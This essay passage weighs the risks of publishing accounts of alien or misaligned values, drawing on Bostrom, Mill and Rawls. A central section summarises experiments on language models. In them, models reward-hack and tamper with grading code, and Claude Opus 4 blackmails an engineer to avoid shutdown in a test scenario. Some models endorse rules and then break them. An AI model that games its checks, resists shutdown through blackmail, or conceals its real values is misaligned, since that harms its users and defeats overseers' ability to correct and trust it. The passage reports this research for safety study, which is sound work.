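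Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) takes the idea of cooperation furthest. Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful entities whose preferences prevail across the cosmos as a whole. They might be distant civilisations, superintelligences, gods or beings running our world as a simulation. They could influence places they can't reach by predicting what the inhabitants will do and basing their actions elsewhere on the prediction. They might also coordinate by modelling each other's choices, and so arrive at shared norms.

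Bostrom argues that we would have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect these norms. To illustrate the moral reasons, he says that if you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. The self-interested reason is that what happens to us may depend on whether we follow the norms. That sounds uncomfortably like Roko's argument, since a powerful mind would treat us well or badly depending on whether we had worked out its wishes and obeyed them. The difference may be whether the host would only withhold help from people who ignored its norms, as a trading partner might, or would deliberately hurt them. If it would hurt them, our reader's policy of refusing threats would require her not to obey, unless she also had moral reasons to. She would also have to find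 out what the norms are, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be much better at that than humans.

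## Language models trained on text about misaligned AI

Researchers can train several versions of a language model on different text and compare how they turn out, which nobody can do with our reader. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude. They learn from an enormous amount of text, some of it about *misaligned AI*, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Several groups have changed how much of this text a model learns from and then checked whether the model behaves worse.

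### How a model learns from a description

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a text, a stage called *pretraining*. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions more accurate. Suppose the text is a story in which engineers are about to switch off an AI. To predict the next sentence well, the model has to represent, at least roughly, what the fictional AI wants and what it would do to get it.

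Developers then turn the model into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they train it on sample conversations and reward the responses they prefer. The assistant still works by predicting text, though. Our reader can work out that the maximizer would melt down a cathedral without causing any damage. But if a model controls a computer and predicts that an AI in its position would copy itself to another machine, writing out the commands could be enough to copy it.

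Language models learn from text about murderers as well as nurses and kings, but they don't act on every value system they can describe. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), models learn many personas, or characters, in pretraining, and later training gets them to play one that fits the training examples. That persona may still behave in unintended ways in new situations. *The persona selection model*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, discusses a related theory. Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

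If this is right, text about AI could affect a model more than text about murderers, because developers tell the model that it is an AI. If most of the AIs in its training text lie and seize power, it may learn to expect this of AI assistants and behave that way itself. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). The model would give up its values just from learning what AIs are usually like, whereas a debunking argument would give an AI a reason to abandon them. But Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that researchers disagree about whether this happens, and quotes Turner calling it "pretty hypothetical".

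To test the idea, researchers have to separate descriptions of bad behaviour from examples of it. An article about an AI that cheats in tests is a description, whereas a transcript in which the assistant cheats is an example, and training on it trains the model to cheat. Only experiments with descriptions bear directly on whether learning about bad values is harmful.

### Documents about reward hacking

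The first experiment concerns *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. For example, a model asked to write a working program might instead alter the code that checks the program. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether models would do this more often after learning from descriptions of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

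The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two collections of documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text. One described a fictional world in which Claude always hacks when it gets the chance, and the other a world in which it never does. The first contained about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) and the second about 92 million. Neither contained examples of hacking, and both used words connected with it about equally often, so any difference in their effects most likely came from what they claimed about Claude.

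Hu and colleagues then gave the models requests that encouraged cheating. One asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and exaggerating the phone's features counted as a hack. In the largest of one series of models, hacking rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after training on the documents about a Claude that hacks, and fell to 3.5% after training instead on the documents about a Claude that doesn't. For a separate model, Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set of documents and fell to 2.9% with the second. Two smaller models in the series only partly fit the pattern. One didn't hack more after training on the first set, and the other, which often failed to stay on task, didn't hack less after training on the second.

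The descriptions had a larger effect on how the models reasoned. Before training on the documents, the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5% of its private notes. This rose to 7.3% after the documents about a Claude that hacks and to 2.2% after the documents about a Claude that doesn't. The second increase may have occurred because some of those documents explained that serving the user is the best way to get reward. Apparently, even a reassuring description can make a model more likely to think about behaviour it is meant to avoid.

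The descriptions had real but modest effects. The documents described a Claude that hacks at every opportunity, yet the models hacked in fewer than one response in ten. More blatant cheating was much rarer. On simple programming tasks, Haiku tried to overwrite the checking code 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.02% for a Haiku not trained on the documents. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They gave the models far more text on one subject than the models would normally get, all of it at the end of pretraining.

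The documents were also false, so strictly speaking they weren't an information hazard. But whether a description of Claude is true depends partly on how Claude behaves, and training Claude on the description can change its behaviour. By contrast, a reader's behaviour can't make most accounts of the paperclip maximizer more or less accurate.

### Models trained from scratch

Commenters on Turner's essay discussed a more natural test, which was to scatter text about misaligned AI through the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, comparing 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 550 billion tokens each, with different amounts of text about AI in the data. Training one model from start to finish cost around $35,000.

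For one version, Tice and colleagues removed nearly all discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For other versions, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents about AIs in difficult situations, with the AIs behaving badly in some versions and well in others. The documents made up about 1% of the training text when spread throughout it. In further versions, the documents appeared only in the last tenth of training, or made up half of a short extra stage at the end.

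Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can either give it the goals the developers want or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 that came from textbooks. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

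| Text about AI in training | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Bad AIs added in last tenth | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| Bad AIs added at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
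| Good AIs added at the very end | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The comparison between ordinary and filtered text comes closest to showing how real writing about AI affects a model, but it is hard to interpret. A model would give the misaligned answer half the time if it guessed at random or always picked the first option, because each question appeared with its answers in both orders. Tice and colleagues report that the model trained on ordinary text favoured one answer position more than the other models did, so its 45% rate of misaligned answers may partly reflect that bias. The filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to stories about misaligned AI.

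Guessing can't explain the 74%, or the 68% on textbook questions, which had no matching documents. The added descriptions clearly changed what these models predicted. But before post-training, a model has learned little except to predict text, so this is only a small step beyond learning what was in the documents. Similarly, someone who has read many stories about dishonest butlers will expect the next butler to be dishonest. The results after post-training are better evidence of how an assistant would behave. In those results, the difference between the model trained on text about bad AIs at the very end and the model trained only on ordinary text shrinks from 29 percentage points to 11.

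Even after post-training, the models only chose between two written answers. They were too weak for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools over many steps. Tice and colleagues also couldn't afford to repeat each training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Another experiment suggests that it matters who the model is told it is. Tice and colleagues trained a model on 28,872 stories in which a virtuous character appeared under a made-up label. When they told the model that it was this character, it gave fewer misaligned answers than a model trained on ordinary text. The evidence is weak, because the model was also trained on filtered text, which may explain some or all of the improvement. But it fits the idea that a model acts on a value system when it takes the role of whoever holds it. If so, text about paperclip maximizers would be most dangerous to a model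 that had learned that AI assistants are paperclip maximizers. A child who keeps hearing that everyone in her family turns out badly is in a similar position, but our reader has no reason to think that the book is about her.

### Training on bad conduct

Models can go wrong more dramatically when they train on examples of unsafe behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) described *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on such behaviour in one narrow area starts behaving badly in others. For example, a model trained only to write programs with hidden security flaws might begin to give users cruel advice about their marriages. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out that the damage is broad but uneven, so the model may answer some kinds of question badly and others normally.

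The model has been practising bad conduct, so this doesn't show that learning about bad values is harmful. It is more like Aneri joining the police than our reader with her book. But what a model has learned from descriptions may affect how far the damage spreads.

Anthropic researchers found evidence of this in models that had learned to hack their rewards and then began to misbehave more widely. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that the researchers used documents to break the link the models had learned between reward hacking and bad behaviour, and the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Adding one line to the model's instructions to say that hacking was acceptable also helped. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes the researchers' similar argument about this simpler remedy. Apparently, a model that has learned that cheats usually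 behave badly in other ways may start to do the same once it has learned to cheat.

The same researchers saw signs that data from earlier AI alignment papers had influenced their models, which is some evidence that published work can affect a model unintentionally. But the data may have included transcripts of AIs misbehaving, so the models may have been trained on examples of misbehavior as well as descriptions of it.

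*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests a related idea in a small artificial setting. The effects of later training on one hard task spread further when the model had seen more unwanted behaviour in pretraining. Relative to the effect on the task itself, the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. However, the pretraining data consisted of examples of the behaviour rather than descriptions of it, so the experiment only covers the effects of early and late examples.

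*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing contact with strange values. The researchers began with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on that model's descriptions of itself. The copy also became misaligned, at a slightly higher rate than the first model, mainly in tasks where it had to act. Training on descriptions written by an ordinary GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

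The fresh copy seems to have acquired bad values by learning about them, but the paper also discusses another possible explanation, *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up another's traits from its writing even when the writing doesn't mention them. If that happened here, what the descriptions said may not have mattered. Researchers could check by having an ordinary model rewrite the descriptions in its own words, then training a fresh copy on the rewritten versions.

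### Science fiction and blackmail

Developers have also suspected fiction as a cause when their own models misbehaved. In one of Anthropic's invented test scenarios, a model reads in company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials.

In the technical report *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame gaps in safety training for Claude's misbehavior. Nearly all of this training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. When a test gave Claude an email account and a motive to misbehave, it apparently treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They think Claude most likely learned this from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude misbehaved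 more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

They then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Training on a large collection of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced blackmail from 65% of trials to 19%.

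Ars Technica (2026), in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, quotes a more confident statement from the company, which attributed the misbehaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments show that good descriptions help, but they don't establish that bad ones caused the problem, because nobody retrained Claude without the science fiction. Good descriptions could improve Claude's behaviour whether it had copied the misbehaviour from fiction or had simply never learned to behave better.

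Stories about good AIs haven't always worked either. Tice and colleagues added a kind and loyal AI companion to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and these stories had much less effect than documents about AIs facing serious choices. They suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply its lessons elsewhere. The stories Kutasov and colleagues used also described the AI's thoughts and reasons for acting, which may have helped. They aren't sure which features of a story matter.

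### How much survives later training

Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to tamper with the checking code fell to zero or nearly zero. Deceptive reasoning returned to normal after every kind of training except one, which left it at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Milder effects, such as flattering users about their politics, sometimes persisted. Hu and colleagues expect that combining several kinds of post-training, as developers usually do, would remove more of the harm.

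But post-training may hide an effect without removing it. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models to be helpful, and afterwards none reasoned much about reward. They then put the models in an environment that rewarded hacking. All the models learned to hack more, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about a Claude that hacks were much more likely to reason about getting reward. So harm from a description might show up only when something else encourages it.

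Good descriptions can also have lasting effects. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models further by rewarding harmless behaviour, the models that had learned from good documents still did better than the others. This was a fairly easy test, because the training pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that good documents would stop a model from learning to hack in an environment that encouraged it.

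In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried a harder test with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work that year, or it can hire whoever is cheapest. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit.

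Both models then trained on 8,192 sample assignments in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice of crew. Because the samples fit both motives, the models could learn which one was right only from the documents. When the two motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second hired the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but changed 164 of the samples (2%) so that the clerk acted against the motive in the documents. The first model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second hired the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. These few examples outweighed a very large number of descriptions. Some of the documents also included worked examples of clerks following the charter. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples for two of the charter's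 rules with general descriptions, the documents were less effective at making the model follow those rules.

After the change, the first model could still explain the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, but it didn't follow the charter when assigning crews. In a version of the experiment that rewarded correct choices, another model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. So although a model stores its knowledge and habits in the same parameters, it can learn a value system thoroughly without acting on it. This is reassuring when the values are bad, but it also means developers can't tell how a model will behave by asking about its values.

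Other evidence cited by Baines and colleagues is mixed. By their account, OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when developers train a model to reason. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when the model was under pressure to misbehave. Baines and colleagues ran most versions of their own experiment only once, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

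If good values learned from documents are this easy to overwrite, bad ones probably are too, which should help a developer whose later training consistently rewards good behaviour. It helps less in situations that the later training never covered, which is where Kutasov and colleagues think Claude went wrong.

### Whether an ignorant model would be safer

Heylighen expected ordinary text to give models decent values. If writing about AI is an exception, developers could remove it before pretraining. This helped a little in Tice and colleagues' experiment. After post-training, the model trained on filtered text gave misaligned answers to 31% of the article questions, compared with 35% for the one trained on ordinary text.

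Adding accounts of AIs behaving well helped far more, reducing the figure to 13%. Tice and colleagues point out that the AIs in these accounts often consider doing something bad and then decide against it. A model trained on them learns about the temptation together with the reason to resist it. The filtered model was trained on very few examples of an AI facing such a choice, so it may not recognise one.

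Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't take an unethical shortcut, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also showed Claude thinking through its values instead of ignoring the shortcut. Claude behaved well in both sets, so the explicit reasoning seems to have caused the larger drop.

Surprisingly, the model that saw text about bad AIs throughout its training behaved better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text, giving misaligned answers 27% of the time, compared with 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that already has a clear idea of it. But the models that saw the same kind of text only near the end of training got worse, and nobody has explained why the timing should matter so much. Each model was trained only once, so it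 would be rash to recommend training models on such text from the start.

The filtered model behaved slightly better than the one trained on ordinary text, so these results don't show that ignorance itself makes a model worse. When Tice and colleagues added good accounts to both kinds of text, the filtered version gave 16% misaligned answers after post-training and the unfiltered version 13%. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered version gave 7% and the unfiltered version 9%. So once a model has good accounts to learn from, removing the rest seems to make little difference.

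These experiments also measure only whether a model itself chooses to do something bad. The argument that ignorance is dangerous is partly about recognising bad values in others, for example when a model judges whether another AI is lying. Someone could test this by showing transcripts from a deceptive AI to a filtered and an unfiltered model and counting how many lies each one catches, but none of these researchers did.

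## Whether to study, publish or withhold such accounts

Developers can decide what a language model reads. No one has that much control over our reader, but authors, teachers and editors influence what she comes across. If an account of alien values could harm her, they have to consider whether to publish it, and in what form.

### What people gain by learning

The most practical reason to study non-human goals is to be able to recognise an agent that has them. Suppose a company's AI does whatever people ask, never complains and keeps requesting more computers. Someone who has only thought about human villains will look for malice or greed and find neither. Someone who has read about paperclip maximizers knows that one would also want more resources, and might behave well until it had them. She won't take the AI's good behaviour as proof that it is safe, though the requests don't show that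 it is misaligned, since a harmless AI with a lot of work would also ask for more computers.

People also need some understanding of non-human goals to argue about which futures would be acceptable. Arun thinks a world of paperclip-making machines might be rich in exploration and culture, while Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would lack nearly everything people care about. A voter who has never considered such minds can hardly judge how much control to give machines. And if a reader has to deal with an alien agent, knowing what it wants will help her find bargains and tell them from threats.

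All of this requires her to describe the agent's values and predict its choices, not to feel the appeal of those values. But people's moral views may also improve when they encounter rival views, and a neutral summary might not be enough for that.

### Mill on hearing the other side

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave four reasons for not silencing an opinion. It may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. Even if the accepted opinion is completely true, people who never hear anyone challenge it will hold it as a prejudice. They may also forget what it means, so that it no longer affects how they live.

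A paperclip maximizer's goal isn't an opinion, so withholding an account of it doesn't deprive anyone of a truth. But learning about the goal could still keep a reader's own beliefs from becoming prejudices. If she thinks cruelty is wrong because every intelligent mind would see that it is, she has never had to find a better reason, and reading about the maximizer could prompt her to look for one. Mill argues that beliefs held without conviction tend to give way before "the slightest semblance of an argument", so withholding the account might make her easier to unsettle later.

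Mill wanted people to hear rival opinions from those who believe them and defend them as well as they can. If an important truth has no opponents, he thought people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. By that standard, an alien's passionate defense of its values would teach a reader more about them than an encyclopedia entry would.

Mill assumes, however, that the reader can weigh what she reads. He thinks human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. A trap, in the sense of the Alignment Research Center memo, would take that ability away. Mill also restricts his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children. And he admits that open debate often makes committed partisans worse and mainly helps the calmer bystander, so his argument is weaker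 for a reader who is frightened or already half converted.

Mill's use of this condition is a reason to be wary of deciding which readers are mature enough. Although he was a great defender of free speech, he excluded whole societies from it. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided it improved them, because he believed they couldn't yet improve through free discussion.

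Mill would probably not have allowed a ban to protect our reader from herself. He held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, though it may warn her or argue with her for her own good. If an account made readers dangerous, other people would need protection too, but Mill still required a close link between words and harm before speech could be punished. He thought newspapers should be free to say that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment. A book that might lead somebody to steal metal one day is more like the newspaper.

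None of this obliges an author to publish. She forces nobody to do anything by leaving a manuscript in a drawer.

### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed a method for improving moral views that now dominates moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts with her judgments about right and wrong, looks for principles that account for them, and revises one or the other when they conflict. Our reader might think both that she is allowed to favour her son over other children and that everyone's interests count equally. She could give up the judgment, give up the principle, or amend the principle to allow for special duties to family. She reaches *reflective equilibrium* when her judgments and principles agree.

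In the narrow version of the method, she only removes inconsistencies from the judgments she began with. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she considers every principle that her judgments might plausibly come to fit, along with the arguments for and against it. Nobody can finish that task, and Rawls compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals. But the ideal still gives her much more reason to learn about a social species that raises its young in common, whose view of parental favouritism she might come to accept, than about a system that values only paperclips.

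The method depends on her judgment at every stage. Carl Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that moral principles can't be derived from morally neutral facts, which leaves people little choice but to appeal to human judgment of some kind. If a book has corrupted her judgment, she will be using that same judgment to look for the corruption.

Rawls guards against this by counting only *considered judgments*, which people make when they are able to decide well, want to, and are in suitable circumstances. They shouldn't be scared or upset, for instance, or stand to gain from the answer. So a reader who has just been kept awake by Roko's basilisk should wait before revising her values. Rawls also let people discard judgments in which they have little confidence, which seems risky here. If an account of the maximizer has shaken her belief that cruelty is wrong, she might discard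 that belief before examining the account. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment at the outset.

Rawls's early paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) set stricter requirements for the person judging, who must know her own biases, be willing to reconsider, and be able to imagine what other people's interests mean to them. However, it considered only human interests and excluded judgments about hypothetical cases, so it would have excluded the maximizer. The wide method allows every kind of thought experiment, but people don't always judge them well. The encyclopedia reports a study in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

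Michael DePaul has developed a version of the method in which someone may end up with completely different moral beliefs from those she started with. He thinks an inquirer must therefore consider how her life and the literature, films and plays she knows have shaped her capacity for moral judgment, and try to ensure that it is neither naive nor corrupted. This counts against both sheltering people from unfamiliar values and exposing them carelessly, because a reader who has met none may judge them as badly as one who has read too many tracts.

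### Reasons for caution

Accounts of alien values might be harmless to nearly everyone and still hurt a few people badly. Bostrom notes that a cartoon with a flashing explosion, shown on Japanese television in 1997, caused mild symptoms in 5–10% of viewers and sent 685 children to hospital, although hysteria may account for some of the cases. Flickering light caused that harm, but an idea, Roko's basilisk, gave one person terrible nightmares. Experiments that compare group averages could easily miss someone like that.

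Exposure is also hard to reverse. A reader can't unread a book, and an author can delay publication but can't withdraw what people have already copied. That is a good reason to wait if the harm might be serious and somebody is about to find out more. If nobody is investigating, waiting just delays the benefits.

Wording may matter as much as content. Bostrom uses the term *evocation hazard* for the risk that the way something is presented will activate undesirable mental states, as a vivid description can when dry prose would not. He also mentions a recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid account of a fine wine. A plain description of the same wine would presumably tempt him less.

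Similarly, an author could state the maximizer's goal in one dry sentence, or write a story in which it watches the last mountain become wire and feels that its long work is nearly over. (A real maximizer might feel nothing of the kind.) Readers of either would learn the goal. If the story is riskier, the author can avoid much of the risk by choosing the dry sentence, without hiding any facts about the maximizer's values.

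### What secrecy costs

Bostrom also describes an *attention hazard*, the risk that comes from drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public. Trying to suppress an idea also draws attention to it, because people infer that it must be powerful. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Yudkowsky's ban had the same effect on Roko's argument. It may also have made the argument more frightening, because readers could see that an expert had thought it worth deleting.

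Secrecy also gives power to the people who keep the secrets. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to classified information is the chief source of many insiders' power and that, unsurprisingly, they consider publication dangerous. If only a small committee had studied alien values, it could tell everyone else which AI systems to trust, and outsiders would have no way to check.

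The committee might also be mistaken. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the gentlest of rulers and philosophers. Marcus persecuted Christians because he thought their religion would dissolve the ties that held society together. People who suppress an opinion sometimes say they don't need to be infallible, because they are suppressing it for being harmful, not for being false. Mill replied that whether an opinion is harmful is as open to dispute as whether it is true.

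Fear of alien values could hurt people whom the values themselves would not have harmed. Bostrom warns that fear of contamination can lead to bigotry. He also describes a related type of hazard, the *knowing-too-much hazard*, in which people become targets because of what they know. In early modern Europe, a woman's supposed knowledge of the occult may have made her more likely to be accused of witchcraft. If people came to believe that alien values were contagious, our reader could lose her job for owning a book that had no effect on her. Good researchers might also avoid the subject to protect their reputations, leaving it to cranks.

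Bostrom thinks the best argument for unlimited free inquiry may itself rest on an information hazard. The argument is that norms of truth-seeking are fragile, and every convenient exception could weaken them. This counts more against bans and deception than against an author who merely decides to write drily.

### Published guidance

Existing guidance is general. Bostrom leaves policy for another paper but lists possible responses, such as investing less in certain research or choosing a suitable format. When the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, he suggests the answer may be to provide more information. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference guide, says that how much information to suppress depends partly on moral questions, such as whether knowledge is good in itself, and partly on what suppression would achieve.

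Convergence Analysis planned rules of thumb about why, when and how to deal with potential information hazards, and later published a post on the subject on LessWrong. It had said that it wanted more nuance than "Always pursue truth!" or "Never risk it!", and that the concept of an information hazard is most useful for large-scale and technological risks. A commenter suggested measuring how far a piece of information is from any concrete harm. That would help with a virus genome, which somebody would have to obtain, synthesise and release before it could cause harm. Direct harm happens as soon as someone reads and understands the information, so it is more useful to ask how many readers would suffer, and how badly.

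### Ways of publishing

An author who worries that an account of non-human values could harm its readers can still publish it openly in any style. She can also describe the values plainly without arguing for them, add a warning, share the account only with chosen readers, or withhold it.

A plain description gives readers nearly everything they need to recognise and predict an agent. But Mill wanted readers to feel the force of a rival outlook, and a plain description doesn't let them do that. It can also mislead, because a dry list of a species' customs may make them look more senseless than they are.

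Whether a warning helps depends on who takes notice of it. Suppose an account would have 10,000 readers, of whom 100 are vulnerable, and that each vulnerable reader loses 200 while everyone else gains 1. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Other readers gain | Vulnerable readers lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 9,900 | 20,000 | −10,100 |
| Warning that puts off 80% of vulnerable readers and 10% of others | 8,910 | 4,000 | 4,910 |
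| Warning that attracts 50 more vulnerable readers | 9,900 | 30,000 | −20,100 |

If each vulnerable reader lost only 5, the account would do more good with no warning than with even the effective one, 9,400 compared with 8,810. So a warning should be specific and boring. "Some readers have found chapter 4 distressing" helps anxious people decide what to skip, whereas "this idea can destroy your mind" is likely to attract readers.

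Restricted circulation has a long history. Mill says the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while lay people needed special permission, which was hard to get. He thought this could produce clever advocates but not open minds, and that in any case nobody could stop everyone else from reading what the educated read. Choosing the readers is also difficult. In 1951 Rawls refused to define a competent judge by the principles she accepts, because such judges' agreement would then be no evidence for those principles. For the same reason, an author who shows her work only to people certain to reject the alien values learns nothing from their rejection.

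Silence avoids the drawbacks of a visible ban, as long as the author doesn't announce what she is withholding. It makes the most sense for an idea that few people would come up with on their own.

### Three cases

A philosophy course on the paperclip maximizer should go ahead openly. The students are adults, the idea is already famous, and almost nobody could be tempted by the goal. The most likely harm is that a student concludes that nothing matters because an intelligent machine might not value what humans do. This danger comes from partial information, so the lecturer should teach the replies along with the problem, ideally in the same week. Because of the order effects, she might also avoid asking students to rewrite their moral principles at the end of an upsetting class.

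The persuasive tract is harder to decide on. Its author might belong to the species that prizes loyalty above everything and would let strangers starve to help a friend. Mill's argument supports publishing it, since it comes from a believer and puts the case as strongly as possible. But it would appeal to a value most readers already hold, and its vividness is what Bostrom warns about. A publisher could label it as advocacy, print a plain description first and include a reply from someone the species would have let starve. Those steps seem enough for an ordinary book, but they wouldn't be enough for a tract that a superintelligence had selected from millions of drafts because it converted the most readers. Readers would have good reason to think that its persuasiveness had little to do with its merits. Until someone knew how it persuaded people, a plain summary would be safer.

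The third case is a detailed model of an agent that makes threats, such as a program that predicts what it would demand and whether it would carry out each threat. A rough description does little harm, because an acausal threat gives the agent nothing unless its target can tell real threats from bluffs. The program might make that possible, so its detail is both useful and dangerous. Its makers could publish their general findings and share the program itself only with a few researchers who have committed themselves to refusing threats. They should let some outsiders inspect the work, given what Kantrowitz says about insiders, and keep the program away from any advanced AI that could model the agent more fully than a human can. But this assumes that the agent is distant and can't send messages. A nearby agent can threaten people whether or not they have seen the program, and they would be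 better off knowing when it is bluffing.
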